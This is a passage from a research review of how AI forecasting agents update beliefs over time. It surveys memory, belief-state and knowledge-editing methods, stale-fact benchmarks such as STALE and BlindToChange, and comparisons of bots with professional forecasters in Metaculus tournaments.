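Goel and colleagues tested three models with and without notes, and all three did better with them. The agents recorded evidence, the reasons for earlier forecasts and lessons from resolved questions. Notes also prevented some overreactions. When a search returned only weak or old articles, an agent with notes often kept its earlier probability, while one without them was more likely to start over and move towards a plausible but unsupported answer.

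The same notes could make an agent overconfident. The researchers saw agents treat their earlier reasons and lessons as established facts and then make confident mistakes, but they don't report how often this happened. A note such as "the governing party will avoid an early election" may have begun as a guess based on two articles. If the agent rereads the note without those articles, it can't tell from the note how weak the evidence was.

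Even the best agent, GPT 5.5, was often overconfident. When its final top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50% in 27% of cases and at least 75% in 9%. GLM 5.1, which revised least, gave a wrong answer a probability of more than 50% in only 4% of cases. Its caution limited its losses, but its forecasts were still poor because it missed news that should have changed them.

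### Comparison with prediction markets and newer models

Some FutureSim questions had matching markets on Polymarket. At times, GPT 5.5 was ahead of the market on Portugal's presidential runoff and on the winner of the Super Bowl, a question with $700 million in trading. It did much worse than the market on the Grammy awards and on a British parliamentary election in Gorton and Denton. On the Nepal question, its revisions came shortly after the market's, a lag the researchers attribute partly to the lack of social media posts in the archive.

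These comparisons show that an agent can make sensible revisions over several weeks, but they cover too few markets to show whether it could beat traders. An agent can be ahead of a market by luck, just as a forecaster who always exaggerates will sometimes do so in the right direction.

Agents can also change their forecasts after seeing those of others. When three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 could see their average forecast, their answers moved closer together, whereas copies that worked separately drifted apart. The scoring rewarded useful disagreement, so the incentives don't explain the convergence. Because all three copies searched the same archive, their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

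There seem to be no FutureSim results for models released since, such as GPT-6 Astra. A FutureSearch benchmark includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, but the models answer each question as of a single date in late April or May 2026. The benchmark can measure how good a model's forecast is on that date, but not how the model would revise it a week later.

### Carrying a belief from step to step

Most forecasting agents add each search result to a growing record and give a probability only at the end. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) proposes a system called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, in which the agent writes down its current beliefs after every search.

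Its belief state contains a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against the event, and the questions still open. The system then repeats a short loop:

1. The model reads the record so far and writes an updated belief state.
2. It chooses an action, such as a web search, opening a page or submitting its forecast.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result and the belief state to the record.

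The loop has at most ten steps. The system runs it five times independently and combines the five forecasts.

One of Murphy's examples shows how unevenly a model can revise its forecast. The question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the change. In one run, the model started at 50% and fell to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 65% when it found the order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed there for seven steps, even after finding that WorldAtlas used fixed images for its maps. It concluded that such images take years to update only when it submitted its forecast, which it lowered to 28%. The five runs averaged 57%, and the site didn't make the change in time.

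The last drop in probability came without a new search result. The model had already found the important fact but hadn't adjusted its forecast for it. Writing down a belief state doesn't guarantee that its probability matches the evidence recorded beside it, but it lets a reader spot the mismatch.

Murphy tested the belief state on 400 ForecastBench questions, using the Brier Index. This score equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 50.

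| Model | Without belief state | Change with belief state | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

Almost all the gain came from questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where the prompt included the crowd's current forecast. On these questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without the belief state and 84.2 with it. Copying the crowd's forecast scored 81.5, so the model's research improved on that forecast only with the belief state.

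Murphy doesn't know why GPT-5.4 failed to benefit from the belief state. Across repeated runs, the belief state reduced the typical spread in the two Gemini models' forecasts from about ten points to three, but it slightly increased the spread in GPT-5.4's. It may mainly help by steadying models whose forecasts would otherwise vary between runs, but it may also lead to better searches.

In a smaller test, the system kept only the latest belief state, action and result. It scored 2.4 points higher than the full version, but the interval ran from −0.17 to 4.36, so the difference may be due to chance. The result gives no sign that a short summary loses essential information, which matters for an agent that can't reread months of articles every day.

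The system made all of these updates during one research session, with the forecast date held fixed. It gathered evidence that already existed, so the experiments don't show how it would update a belief state written on Monday when news breaks on Thursday.

### Why explicit Bayesian calculation did worse

In the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, the language model writes down each new probability. Murphy also tried calculating the probability with Bayes' rule. For each search result, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen and how typical it would be if it weren't. The program turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio and used it to update the odds.

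On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, compared with 70.4 for the model's own updates. The starting probabilities alone scored 63.1. The method had an advantage in this comparison because Murphy chose its most important setting using the same 80 questions.

That setting reduces the weight of each piece of evidence, which is necessary because several search results often repeat the same story. The best version of the program raised each ratio to the power of 0.35.

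A fixed discount this strong can prevent overreaction to ten copies of a rumor, but it would be a serious problem when news breaks because it also limits the reaction to one decisive report. The largest ratio the ratings allow is (10 + 0.5) / (0 + 0.5) = 21, where the added 0.5 prevents division by zero. Raising this ratio to the power of 0.35 reduces it to 2.9. A single search result could therefore raise the probability of the leader's departure from 10% to no more than 24%, even if it was an official announcement of the leader's resignation.

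The contrast with the protein experiments suggests that judging evidence is harder for these models than calculating with it. Filbry and colleagues supplied the likelihoods, and the best models used them almost perfectly. Murphy's method had to derive the likelihoods from a model's ratings, and precise arithmetic couldn't make up for poor ratings.

### Telling underreaction from caution

A forecast that barely moves after a dramatic headline may be correct. The forecaster may have expected the news, or the article may repeat an earlier report. The source may be unreliable, or the event may have little bearing on the question's resolution criteria. One small revision is not enough to tell whether the forecaster was careful or failed to react.

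Outcomes over many questions can show whether small revisions were right or too small. Suppose a forecaster moves from 40% to 45% on 200 separate questions after similar news. If about 90 of the events happen, the revisions were right. If 120 happen, the forecaster should have moved to 60%, four times as far.

The same idea works for revisions of different sizes. An evaluator subtracts the old forecast from each question's outcome, coded 0 or 1, then fits a line across all the questions to predict this difference from the revision. The slope is 1 for a forecaster that revises correctly, because after a rise of ten points the event should happen ten percentage points more often than the old forecast implied. A slope of 2 means the revisions were half as large as they should have been, and a slope below 1 means they were too large. The test needs many resolved questions, and questions affected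 by the same news provide less evidence than unrelated ones.

An evaluator can get an earlier sign of underreaction from the revisions themselves. Suppose the evidence supports an election forecast of 46%, but the forecaster moves only halfway there each day. Its forecast will go from 16% to 31%, then 38.5%, then about 42%, with no further news, so each rise predicts another. A forecaster that is properly cautious won't show this pattern. Random variation can hide the pattern, so the evaluator should again average several runs.

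An agent that is cautious about new evidence should still revise some forecasts when nothing new has happened. The probability that an event will happen before a deadline should fall gradually as days pass without news, and an agent that follows FutureSim's instruction to skip questions without new evidence will miss that decline. Its operator could avoid this by scheduling reviews of every open forecast.

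## Updates that leave related beliefs out of date

Anne Hidalgo left office as mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026, one of the events that Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi used in *BlindToChange* (2026) to test AI agents. Suppose an agent that forecasts European politics had stored these notes over the winter:

- Anne Hidalgo is mayor of Paris.
- Hidalgo will sign a transport pledge on the city's behalf in June.
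- Paris will join the pledge this year, with a probability of 80%.

In late March, the agent reads that a new mayor has taken office. The article mentions neither Hidalgo nor the pledge. If the agent records the new mayor but still expects Hidalgo to sign, it has made a partial update, revising one belief but not another that depends on it. The agent also needs to recheck the 80% forecast, which may still be right, for example if the city council has already voted to join.

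*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which new evidence can undermine an old belief without openly contradicting it. In a same-fact conflict, the old and new evidence concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In a knock-on conflict, the new evidence concerns a different fact that affects the old one. For example, if a user who cycles to work breaks a leg playing basketball, a plan for this week's commute shouldn't involve a bicycle. In the Paris example, the change of mayor creates a same-fact conflict with the note that Hidalgo is mayor and a knock-on conflict with the note that Hidalgo will sign.

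### The STALE benchmark

Chao and colleagues' benchmark has 400 scenarios, split evenly between the two kinds. For each scenario, language models wrote an old statement and a newer one that undermines it, then turned each statement into a conversation between a user and an assistant. Human experts reviewed the results. The researchers then placed the two conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

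They asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all:

- **Noticing the change.** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **Rejecting an outdated premise.** Since the user cycles every day, can the assistant draw up a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Acting on the change.** Can the assistant suggest a commute plan for this week?

The commute question mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg, so the model has to infer that the injury matters. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders 95.8% of the time.

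| System | Conflict | Notices | Rejects premise | Acts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same-fact | 92.0% | 30.0% | 71.0% | 55.2% |
| | Knock-on | 69.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Same-fact | 76.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% | 31.3% |
| | Knock-on | 42.0% | 3.5% | 23.0% | |
| GPT-5.4 | Same-fact | 35.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 15.7% |
| | Knock-on | 9.0% | 2.0% | 17.0% | |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine models tested, with 55.2% correct overall. It identified most changes when asked about them, but usually accepted the old fact when a question assumed it. It did worse on knock-on conflicts in every test.

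The low scores for rejecting a premise may exaggerate the problem. Months or years can pass between the two statements, and an injured leg can heal in that time. If somebody now asks for help because the user cycles every day, the question is some evidence that the user is cycling again. A good assistant would check, but going along with the premise is less foolish than a score of 2% suggests.

Some of the knock-on scenarios also have debatable answers. In one, a user has grown used to life in Portland and later mentions that dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors, where it turned up in a boot. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. The scenarios were written by a model prompted to plant clues like a mystery novelist, so the changes in them are probably harder to spot than most changes that people mention to an assistant.

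### Why finding the new fact was not enough

The nine models read the histories directly, including both the old statement and the new one. They didn't have to search for the new statement, so their failures came from not connecting it with the old one or not using it in the answer.

Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory systems, which store extracts from conversations and retrieve a few for each question. All five ran on the older model GPT-4o mini and scored between 5.1% and 17.8%. The researchers traced what happened to the evidence inside LightMem, which scored highest.

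LightMem retrieved the new statement for 77.5% of the questions about noticing a change or rejecting a premise, and for 67.8% of the questions about acting on the change. When it had retrieved the statement, it still failed 56% of the questions about noticing, 99% of those about rejecting a premise and 79% of those about acting.

One cause was that LightMem rarely resolved the conflict when the new statement came in. It found the corresponding old statement 60.5% of the time but marked only 3.3% of those for revision, or about 2% of all cases. In the rest, it kept both statements as if they were equally current. When a later question mentioned cycling, the old statement resembled the question more closely and usually ranked first.

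But ranking can't explain all the failures. On the questions about acting, the old statement ranked first only 25.5% of the time, and most answers still failed. The model seems to have treated the injury as background rather than as a reason to change the plan.

### Tests on public events

Almost all of this evidence concerns the private lives of invented users. An assistant usually knows about a user's leg only from the conversation, whereas an AI forecaster following the news can look up who is mayor of Paris again at any time. Phukan and colleagues tested whether agents repeat such searches.

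The researchers collected 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, all after the tested models' knowledge cutoffs. For each event, they wrote a direct question and a request that depended on the event without mentioning it. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March. The direct question was whether Hoare was alive. The indirect request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book on programming languages. An agent failed if it recommended Hoare.

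The researchers kept a request only if the model recommended the person in all three trials without search, so an agent with search that left the person out had probably discovered the change. The table gives the share of correct answers at high reasoning effort, using each company's own search tool.

| Model | Deaths, direct | Deaths, indirect | Departures, direct | Departures, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
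| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 91.0% | 74.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% | 89.6% | 72.2% |

The gap between noticing a change and acting on it therefore also exists for public events, although GPT-5.4 nearly closed it. At low effort, however, GPT-5.4 got only 57.5% of the indirect requests about deaths right.

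Phukan and colleagues ran the models with a shared search tool so that they could read every query. Unlike in STALE, most of the failures on deaths came from agents that never made a search that could have revealed the death. Such cases made up at least three quarters of these failures in 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort. Claude Opus 4.7 made no search for 23% of these requests, even at high effort. When it made at least two searches, its accuracy was close to that of the other models.

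More reasoning helped almost entirely because it led agents to search more. In cases involving deaths, going from low to high reasoning effort cut failures from missing or unrelated searches by 28.9 percentage points and raised accuracy by 28.1 points. Agents were more likely to check whether someone still held an office, presumably because offices change hands routinely. But an agent that checks only facts that often change will miss unexpected news such as a death or a coup.

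STALE's finding about outdated premises probably applies to news too. When Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots with search, the chatbots did much worse on news questions that contained a false detail. It is less certain that knock-on changes are also harder for news, because Phukan and colleagues' indirect requests all depended on the consequences of a change, with none that depended on the changed fact itself for comparison. They also scored recommendations, so their results don't show whether an agent would change a probability by the right amount.

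An agent can verify only the assumptions it thinks of. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where to go on safari after a drought has driven the animals away from a popular reserve. The agent confirms that the reserve is open and recommends it. An agent that knows about the drought can easily infer that there will be fewer animals, but one planning a safari would have to think of drought among the many things that could spoil the trip. This favors checking which stored beliefs each piece of news affects, as well as checking a forecast's assumptions when the forecast next runs.

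### Changing the model's weights

In BlindToChange, the outdated belief came from the model's training. Researchers have tried to correct such beliefs by knowledge editing, which changes some of a model's weights to change its answer about one fact. An edit should also change whatever follows from that fact and leave everything else alone. If an edit changes the model's answer about who is mayor of Paris, it should also change the answer about who runs the French capital's city hall, but not about who wrote *Les Misérables*.

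Researchers call an update's effects on other facts ripple effects. *ChainEdit* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues with the first systematic test of these effects, RippleEdits, in 2024. The test checks whether an update changes the related facts it should and leaves others unchanged.

Early editing methods usually got the logical consequences of an edit wrong. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits about well-known subjects. MEMIT got 19% of the logical consequences right, AlphaEdit 21%, and the paper's own method, also called SUIT, 26%. AlphaEdit and SUIT both scored 100% on one test of whether an edit left other facts unchanged. On another test, which covers facts about the same subject that the edit shouldn't affect, AlphaEdit scored 60% and SUIT 50%.

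More recent results are still poor. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) found that typical methods made about 63% of the intended changes and disturbed about 65% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. Some of the damage is hard to anticipate because it reaches facts about other subjects. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) proposes predicting it from how similarly the model represents two facts internally.

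Training a model on the news has a similar weakness. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) tested models after further training on updated facts, using indirect questions like those in BlindToChange. The models still tended to answer from the old facts. *New News* (2025) found that models were much better at working out the implications of invented news when it was in the prompt than after ordinary training on it. Training the model on questions and answers it had written about the news narrowed the gap.

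These results favor giving an AI forecaster the news as text. Training it on the news could still help it decide what to check. Phukan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on reports of a person's failing health might be more likely to check whether that person is still alive.

### Recording why a belief is held

Computer scientists worked on partial updates long before language models. McAllester (1990) recounts in *Truth Maintenance* that Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system in a 1978 master's thesis at MIT. Doyle published a journal paper on it in 1979. The system stores each belief with the other beliefs that support it, called its justifications. Doyle later described such a system as keeping track of "what information has been computed from what".

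The system labels each belief it currently accepts IN and every other belief OUT. In the Paris example, the belief that Hidalgo will sign the pledge rests on the belief that Hidalgo is mayor. When a new mayor takes office, the system labels "Hidalgo is mayor" OUT, follows the recorded link and labels "Hidalgo will sign" OUT too. The belief that Paris will join stays IN because it has another justification, the council's vote. If the system finds a contradiction, it uses the links to work out the smallest set of assumptions it has to give up, according to *From Doyle to AGM* (2026).

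The links make this easy, but notes in ordinary language usually have none. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, adapt Doyle's idea to an agent's written memory and identify three differences. A language model has to infer how new evidence affects an old note. The labels IN and OUT are too crude for an agent that has to rank its notes, so PACMI adds a label for notes that need verification. And the agent shouldn't delete an out-of-date note, because "Hidalgo was mayor of Paris in 2025" is still the right answer to a question about 2025.

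However, PACMI does not solve the problem of finding links between existing notes. Human-designed annotations supplied them in its 100 test cases. Following those links reduced wrong answers from 11 to 3 out of 300, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Even replacing an outdated fact takes some interpretation. *StaleBench* (2026) points out that a system can do this only if it recognizes that the old and new statements describe the same fact. For example, "Hidalgo runs Paris" and "the city's new mayor took office on Sunday" share no words. Forecasts are harder to update because they rarely depend entirely on one reason. Losing one reason might justify lowering a forecast from 80% to 60%, and working out how far to move linked probabilities is a separate problem.

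### Revising memory when news arrives

Chao and colleagues built a system called CUPMem that resolves conflicts when new information enters memory, before anybody asks a question. It works in three stages:

1. **Extract and judge.** A language model picks out statements in the new conversation that might change what the system believes. It compares them with candidate old memories and decides whether to keep each one, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown.
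2. **Search for knock-on effects.** The candidates include memories about the same subject, memories in areas that the change might affect and a limited number from elsewhere. News of an injury, for example, leads the system to look at the user's routines as well as the user's health.
3. **Restrict the answer.** When a question arrives, the system treats only active memories as current. It can use stale ones as history, and if a question assumes a stale fact, the system blocks that assumption.

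The "unknown" label matters for news because an article might establish that a minister has resigned without naming a successor. With the label, the system can stop relying on the old name before it has a new one.

CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%. It rejected outdated premises 78% of the time in same-fact conflicts and 75% in knock-on conflicts, where GPT-4o mini alone had scored zero. It detected about 90% of the changes but acted on only 32% of same-fact changes and 43% of knock-on changes. Part of that gap probably comes from the weak model writing the answers. In a later test by another team, CUPMem with the much larger Qwen3.5-122B acted on 75% of knock-on changes.

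The system cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. It also relies on a fixed list of areas of life, such as health and routine, to decide where to look for effects. Its designers chose these areas without using the list from which the benchmark was generated, but both lists cover everyday life. A comparable list for the news would be harder to write, since a drought can affect a safari, a harvest and an election.

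### Proposing links and then verifying them

Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, look for links only when an agent needs its old notes again. In their tests, an agent leaves a team, four others continue to change the shared plans, and the agent returns. For example, the team replaces a hotel while the returning agent's itinerary still names the old one. TRACE then takes these steps:

1. It combines the agent's saved notes with the changes made since it left.
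2. It removes notes that a later record explicitly replaces or revokes.
3. A broad scan proposes later events that might undermine each remaining note.
4. A stricter check looks at each proposed pair and decides whether the event really makes the note unusable for the current task.
5. The program selects notes that cover the agent's unfinished work, and blocks or resets the return if it can't cover enough of it.

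The scan avoids examining every note against every event in detail. A forecaster needs something similar, because comparing each of the 244,000 articles that arrived during the FutureSim simulation with each of its 330 questions would take about 80 million checks.

On STALE's knock-on conflicts, TRACE reached 52.3% accuracy with a Qwen model, compared with 30.0% for the best alternative. The figures were 88.8% and 70.3% with Gemini 3 Flash, and 54.4% and 26.9% with a DeepSeek model. When Xiong and colleagues removed TRACE's search for implicit conflicts, the Qwen model's score fell by almost 26 points, so the search accounted for much of the gain.

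Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% without TRACE, well above the 46% that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged on knock-on conflicts in the original benchmark. The two studies presented the histories differently, which seems to affect scores as much as some of the remedies do.

A smaller comparison on 60 knock-on scenarios, with the Qwen model, shows what the extra accuracy costs.

| Method | Correct answers | Tokens per scenario |
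|---|---|---|
| Three cheaper memory methods | 30% to 33% | About 217,000 |
| TRACE | 58.9% | About 500,000 |
| CUPMem | 80.6% | About 1,995,000 |

CUPMem used four times as many tokens as TRACE because it maintained the whole memory as information arrived. The extra work might be worthwhile for a memory that an agent consults constantly, but much of it is wasted if most notes never come up again.

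TRACE gave no consistent benefit when updates explicitly replaced old facts, since ordinary memory systems could already handle such updates. It also got worse as absences grew longer. In the smaller comparison, accuracy fell from 73% for the shortest absences to 43% for the longest, while token use roughly doubled. An agent returning to an election forecast after two quiet days would therefore have a better chance of being accurate than one returning after two months of news.

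### Checking the draft answer

A system can also look for outdated assumptions after it has drafted an answer. Checking each claim in the draft can miss some of them, because a plan can depend on an outdated fact without mentioning it. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, give the example of weekend suggestions that suit Seattle, written for a user who has moved to Austin. Such a draft can assume that the user lives in Seattle without saying so.

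Sun and He measured how often GPT-5.5 could identify the outdated assumption by examining a draft's claims. It succeeded for 88% of answers about whether something had changed, all answers to questions with an outdated premise, and only 38% of open-ended plans and recommendations.

Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also starts from the facts that have changed. It puts them in a timeline and checks the draft against the current value of each one. A model then proposes changes, such as "lived in Seattle, now lives in Austin", and quotes the evidence for the old and new values. A program checks that each quotation comes from a real entry in memory and that the evidence for the new value is more recent. If the change passes, the system rewrites the answer. If the current value is unclear, it answers and asks the user to confirm.

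Claude Sonnet 5 with retrieved extracts scored 39.5% on all 400 STALE scenarios. An earlier version of the audit raised this to 68.6%, and the full version raised it to 73.6%. A version with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the proposed changes, scored 69.2%, so most of the full version's gain over the earlier one came from acting on those changes rather than from extra computation. These scores aren't directly comparable with CUPMem's 68.0% because CUPMem used a much weaker model.

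The audit cost about $0.34 for the three questions in a scenario and added about five seconds to an answer. The full version also rewrote 80% of answers in cases without conflict, mostly by adding unnecessary questions for the user. A version that made only repairs rewrote 3% of those answers and still scored 72.3% on STALE. Neither the full version nor a stricter one produced a significant gain on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

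The program checks a quotation's source and date, but not whether the new statement replaces the old one. When Sun and He gave it 290 pairs where the new statement didn't do so, it accepted all of them. This would be a serious weakness with news, because an article published on Tuesday can describe the situation on Sunday. A forecaster that ranked reports by publication date alone would let that article override a correct report from Monday.

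### Writing down the reasons in advance

CUPMem, TRACE and StateAuditor all have to work out afterwards what an old belief depended on. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* that it is much easier to record this when the agent forms the belief, because the reasons are available then.

One example comes from software. An agent checks that a library is safe to publish and stores the result. The library uses a model signed with a digital key, and weeks later a security notice announces that the key's owner has revoked it. The notice doesn't mention the library, and a request to publish the library doesn't mention the key, so a search for one may not find the other. In simulated histories, an agent with ordinary notes published 62% of the items that had become unsafe in this way. An agent that could read its entire memory at once still published 25%.

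Wang and colleagues' system, Tether, stores a list of dependencies with each result. When a dependency fails, a program follows the links through the whole memory, as Doyle's did, and marks the results that depend on it as unsettled, which the agent must then check again. Tether reduced unsafe publications to 0.3% and used 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything each time. Rechecking every stored result after any failure was just as safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

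An AI forecaster could do the same by storing "depends on Hidalgo being mayor" with its forecast, whereas agents in FutureSim sometimes treated their old reasons as established facts. But Tether's results depend on complete links. When the conversations that stated the dependencies were separate from the ones that recorded the results, unsafe publications rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Forecasters would probably miss even more links, because an election forecast can depend on conditions that nobody thought to write down.

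### Dropping a belief that still has support

A system that looks for outdated beliefs can also discard good ones. Suppose the newspaper in the election example retracts its report that the leader is ill. The forecast of an early election should fall if the illness was the only reason for raising it, but it should stay high if the government has meanwhile lost its majority.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on a simple version of this problem. The models had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. All the models first chose the right candidate. The researchers then withdrew that candidate's priority. The models correctly switched 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but correctly kept their answer only 46.7% of the time when the original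 candidate had the highest score. They often seemed to treat losing one reason for choosing a candidate as a reason to reject it.

A short written explanation before the answer raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence improved results in such cases by an average of only 3.2 points across four tasks. Training on examples helped much more, but the benefit carried over poorly to other kinds of problems.

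Marking a belief as unsettled, as Tether does, reduces this risk because the agent has to check the remaining evidence before it decides. After the retraction, a forecaster would run the election question again with the report of the lost majority in the model's input, instead of automatically restoring the forecast it gave before the illness.

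## What live forecasting tournaments show

In a live tournament, AI forecasters (bots) answer open questions about real events, often competing with people. Metaculus runs two kinds. In its bot tournaments, a bot has a short window to answer each question, and only its last forecast counts. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, forecasts stand for weeks and entrants can revise their forecasts at any point in that time. A bot that reacts slowly to news can therefore do well in the bot tournaments but badly in the Cup.

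### Two tournaments, two scoring rules

According to Metaculus, each question stayed open for 24 hours when the bot tournaments began in July 2024. By spring 2026, the window was 90 minutes, and a new question opened every two hours, day and night. Ten professional forecasters answered a third of the same questions. They had three days for each one, and the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes. After a question closed, nobody could revise a forecast, even if the outcome was months away.

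Metaculus compares the two sides with a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question, it takes the median forecast of each team and calculates:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

If the bots gave the actual outcome 30% and the Pros gave it 60%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.5) = −69. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. Unlike the Brier score, this measure has no lower limit, so a forecaster can lose a great many points by giving a very low probability to something that happens. A forecaster that put 2% on Maduro being in US custody would have scored −389 against a rival at 98%.

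The Cup uses the peer score, which is also logarithmic but compares each forecaster with all the others and averages the result over the question's lifetime. Days without a forecast score zero.

The two rules can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose the election question is open for 30 days, and both a bot and a human start at 16%. After ten days, news of the leader's illness raises the right forecast to 46%, where it stays. The bot moves at once, but only to 36%, while the human moves to 46% three days later. The table gives the bot's score against the human.

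| | Forecasts at the close | Average over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Election called | −24.5 | −5.8 |
| No election | +17.0 | +6.9 |
| Expected score | −2.1 | +1.1 |

The human judged the news better and wins if only the last forecast counts, but the bot wins if every day counts, because it updated three days earlier. With these numbers, the bot wins under daily scoring if the human takes more than about 1.7 days to respond.

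### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus has published six comparisons between a team of top bots and the Pros. It chooses the bots by their results on questions that the Pros don't answer, so lucky answers to the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
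| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. A score of −0.26 means they gave it about 0.3% less. The p-value of 0.935 means two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. The first four seasons showed no clear trend, and almost all the improvement came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026.

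Better models explain some of the improvement, and better scaffolds probably explain some too. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search the news and then answer a prompt of about 30 lines. The best one came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

Individual Pros led the bots more clearly than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. In summer, four Pros did, and bots took four of the top ten places, Wilson reports. Adding weaker bots to the bot team also lowered its score. In summer, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

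The schedule may have helped the bots. A Pro who answered on the first day and didn't return would have missed up to three days of news that the bots could read. But the Pros could discuss each question with one another and revise their forecasts until it closed, so this advantage was probably small.

The tournament also gives bot makers little reason to prepare for surprises. In spring, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no. Metaculus reminds its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This advice suits ordinary questions, but it could make a bot update its forecast too little on the morning of an event like the Maduro raid.

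### Linked questions

In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus tested whether forecasts on linked questions added up. One set concerned the total value of all cryptocurrencies on 29 September:

- **A:** Will it be more than $1.5 trillion?
- **B:** Will it be more than $2 trillion?
- **C:** Will it be more than $1.5 trillion but no more than $2 trillion?

A happens exactly when B or C happens, and B and C can't both happen, so P(A) should equal P(B) + P(C). Each Pro's forecasts were consistent, and in the Pros' median forecast, P(B) + P(C) averaged 1.02 times P(A). In the bot team's median forecast, the sum averaged 1.24 times P(A), and most individual bots did considerably worse. At that ratio, if the bots had put A at 60%, their forecasts for B and C would have added up to 74%.

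The bots may have made this error because they overestimated unlikely events in general. In the same tournament, events that the bot team rated about 29% likely happened only 12% of the time. A forecaster who does this inflates A once, but B and C once each. Changes in cryptocurrency prices between runs are a less likely cause, because they should push the total down as often as up.

This seems to be the only time a live tournament has directly tested bots' forecasts on linked questions, and Metaculus doesn't appear to have published a repeat. The result is weak evidence about current systems because Metaculus' own bots in that tournament ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

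A change of format has also removed many opportunities for the same mistake. In 2024, the tournament turned numerical questions into yes-or-no questions about thresholds. In spring 2026, 31% of the questions instead asked for a full probability distribution, for example over the number of vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The threshold probabilities within one distribution are automatically consistent with each other, but a bot could still contradict itself if a separate question asked whether Tesla would beat its previous record.

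The new schedule makes such contradictions harder to interpret. Each question closes half an hour before the next one opens, so two linked questions are never open at once. If a bot's answers to them conflict, it may have read different news for each. A researcher could look for pairs with no relevant news in between, but nobody seems to have done this.

The tournament's organizers treat links between questions mainly as a statistical problem. A single mpox outbreak, for example, could settle questions about 15 countries, and counting each one fully would overstate the evidence about forecasters' skill. In 2024, Metaculus therefore proposed giving each question in a linked group of N a weight of log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1). Three linked questions would each get a weight of one half, so together they would count as one and a half questions.

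Giving related questions less weight makes the rankings fairer but also reduces the penalty for mishandling one event across many questions. One bot had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms. Weighting the questions moved it from 13th place to 6th, and Metaculus attributed much of the rise to the smaller weight on those three.

Bot makers' reports are weak evidence that checking related forecasts helps. In Metaculus' spring survey, bots that checked similar questions or prediction markets tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.34, but the result was not significant after correcting for the 33 features tested. Any benefit might also come from the bot seeing a crowd's forecast rather than from making its own answers consistent.

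AI systems have been weak at conditional forecasts, which they need in order to use news about one question to update their forecasts on another. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested AI systems around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top human forecasters, and they were preparing a new benchmark to measure the gap.

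### Does constant updating explain success in the Cup?

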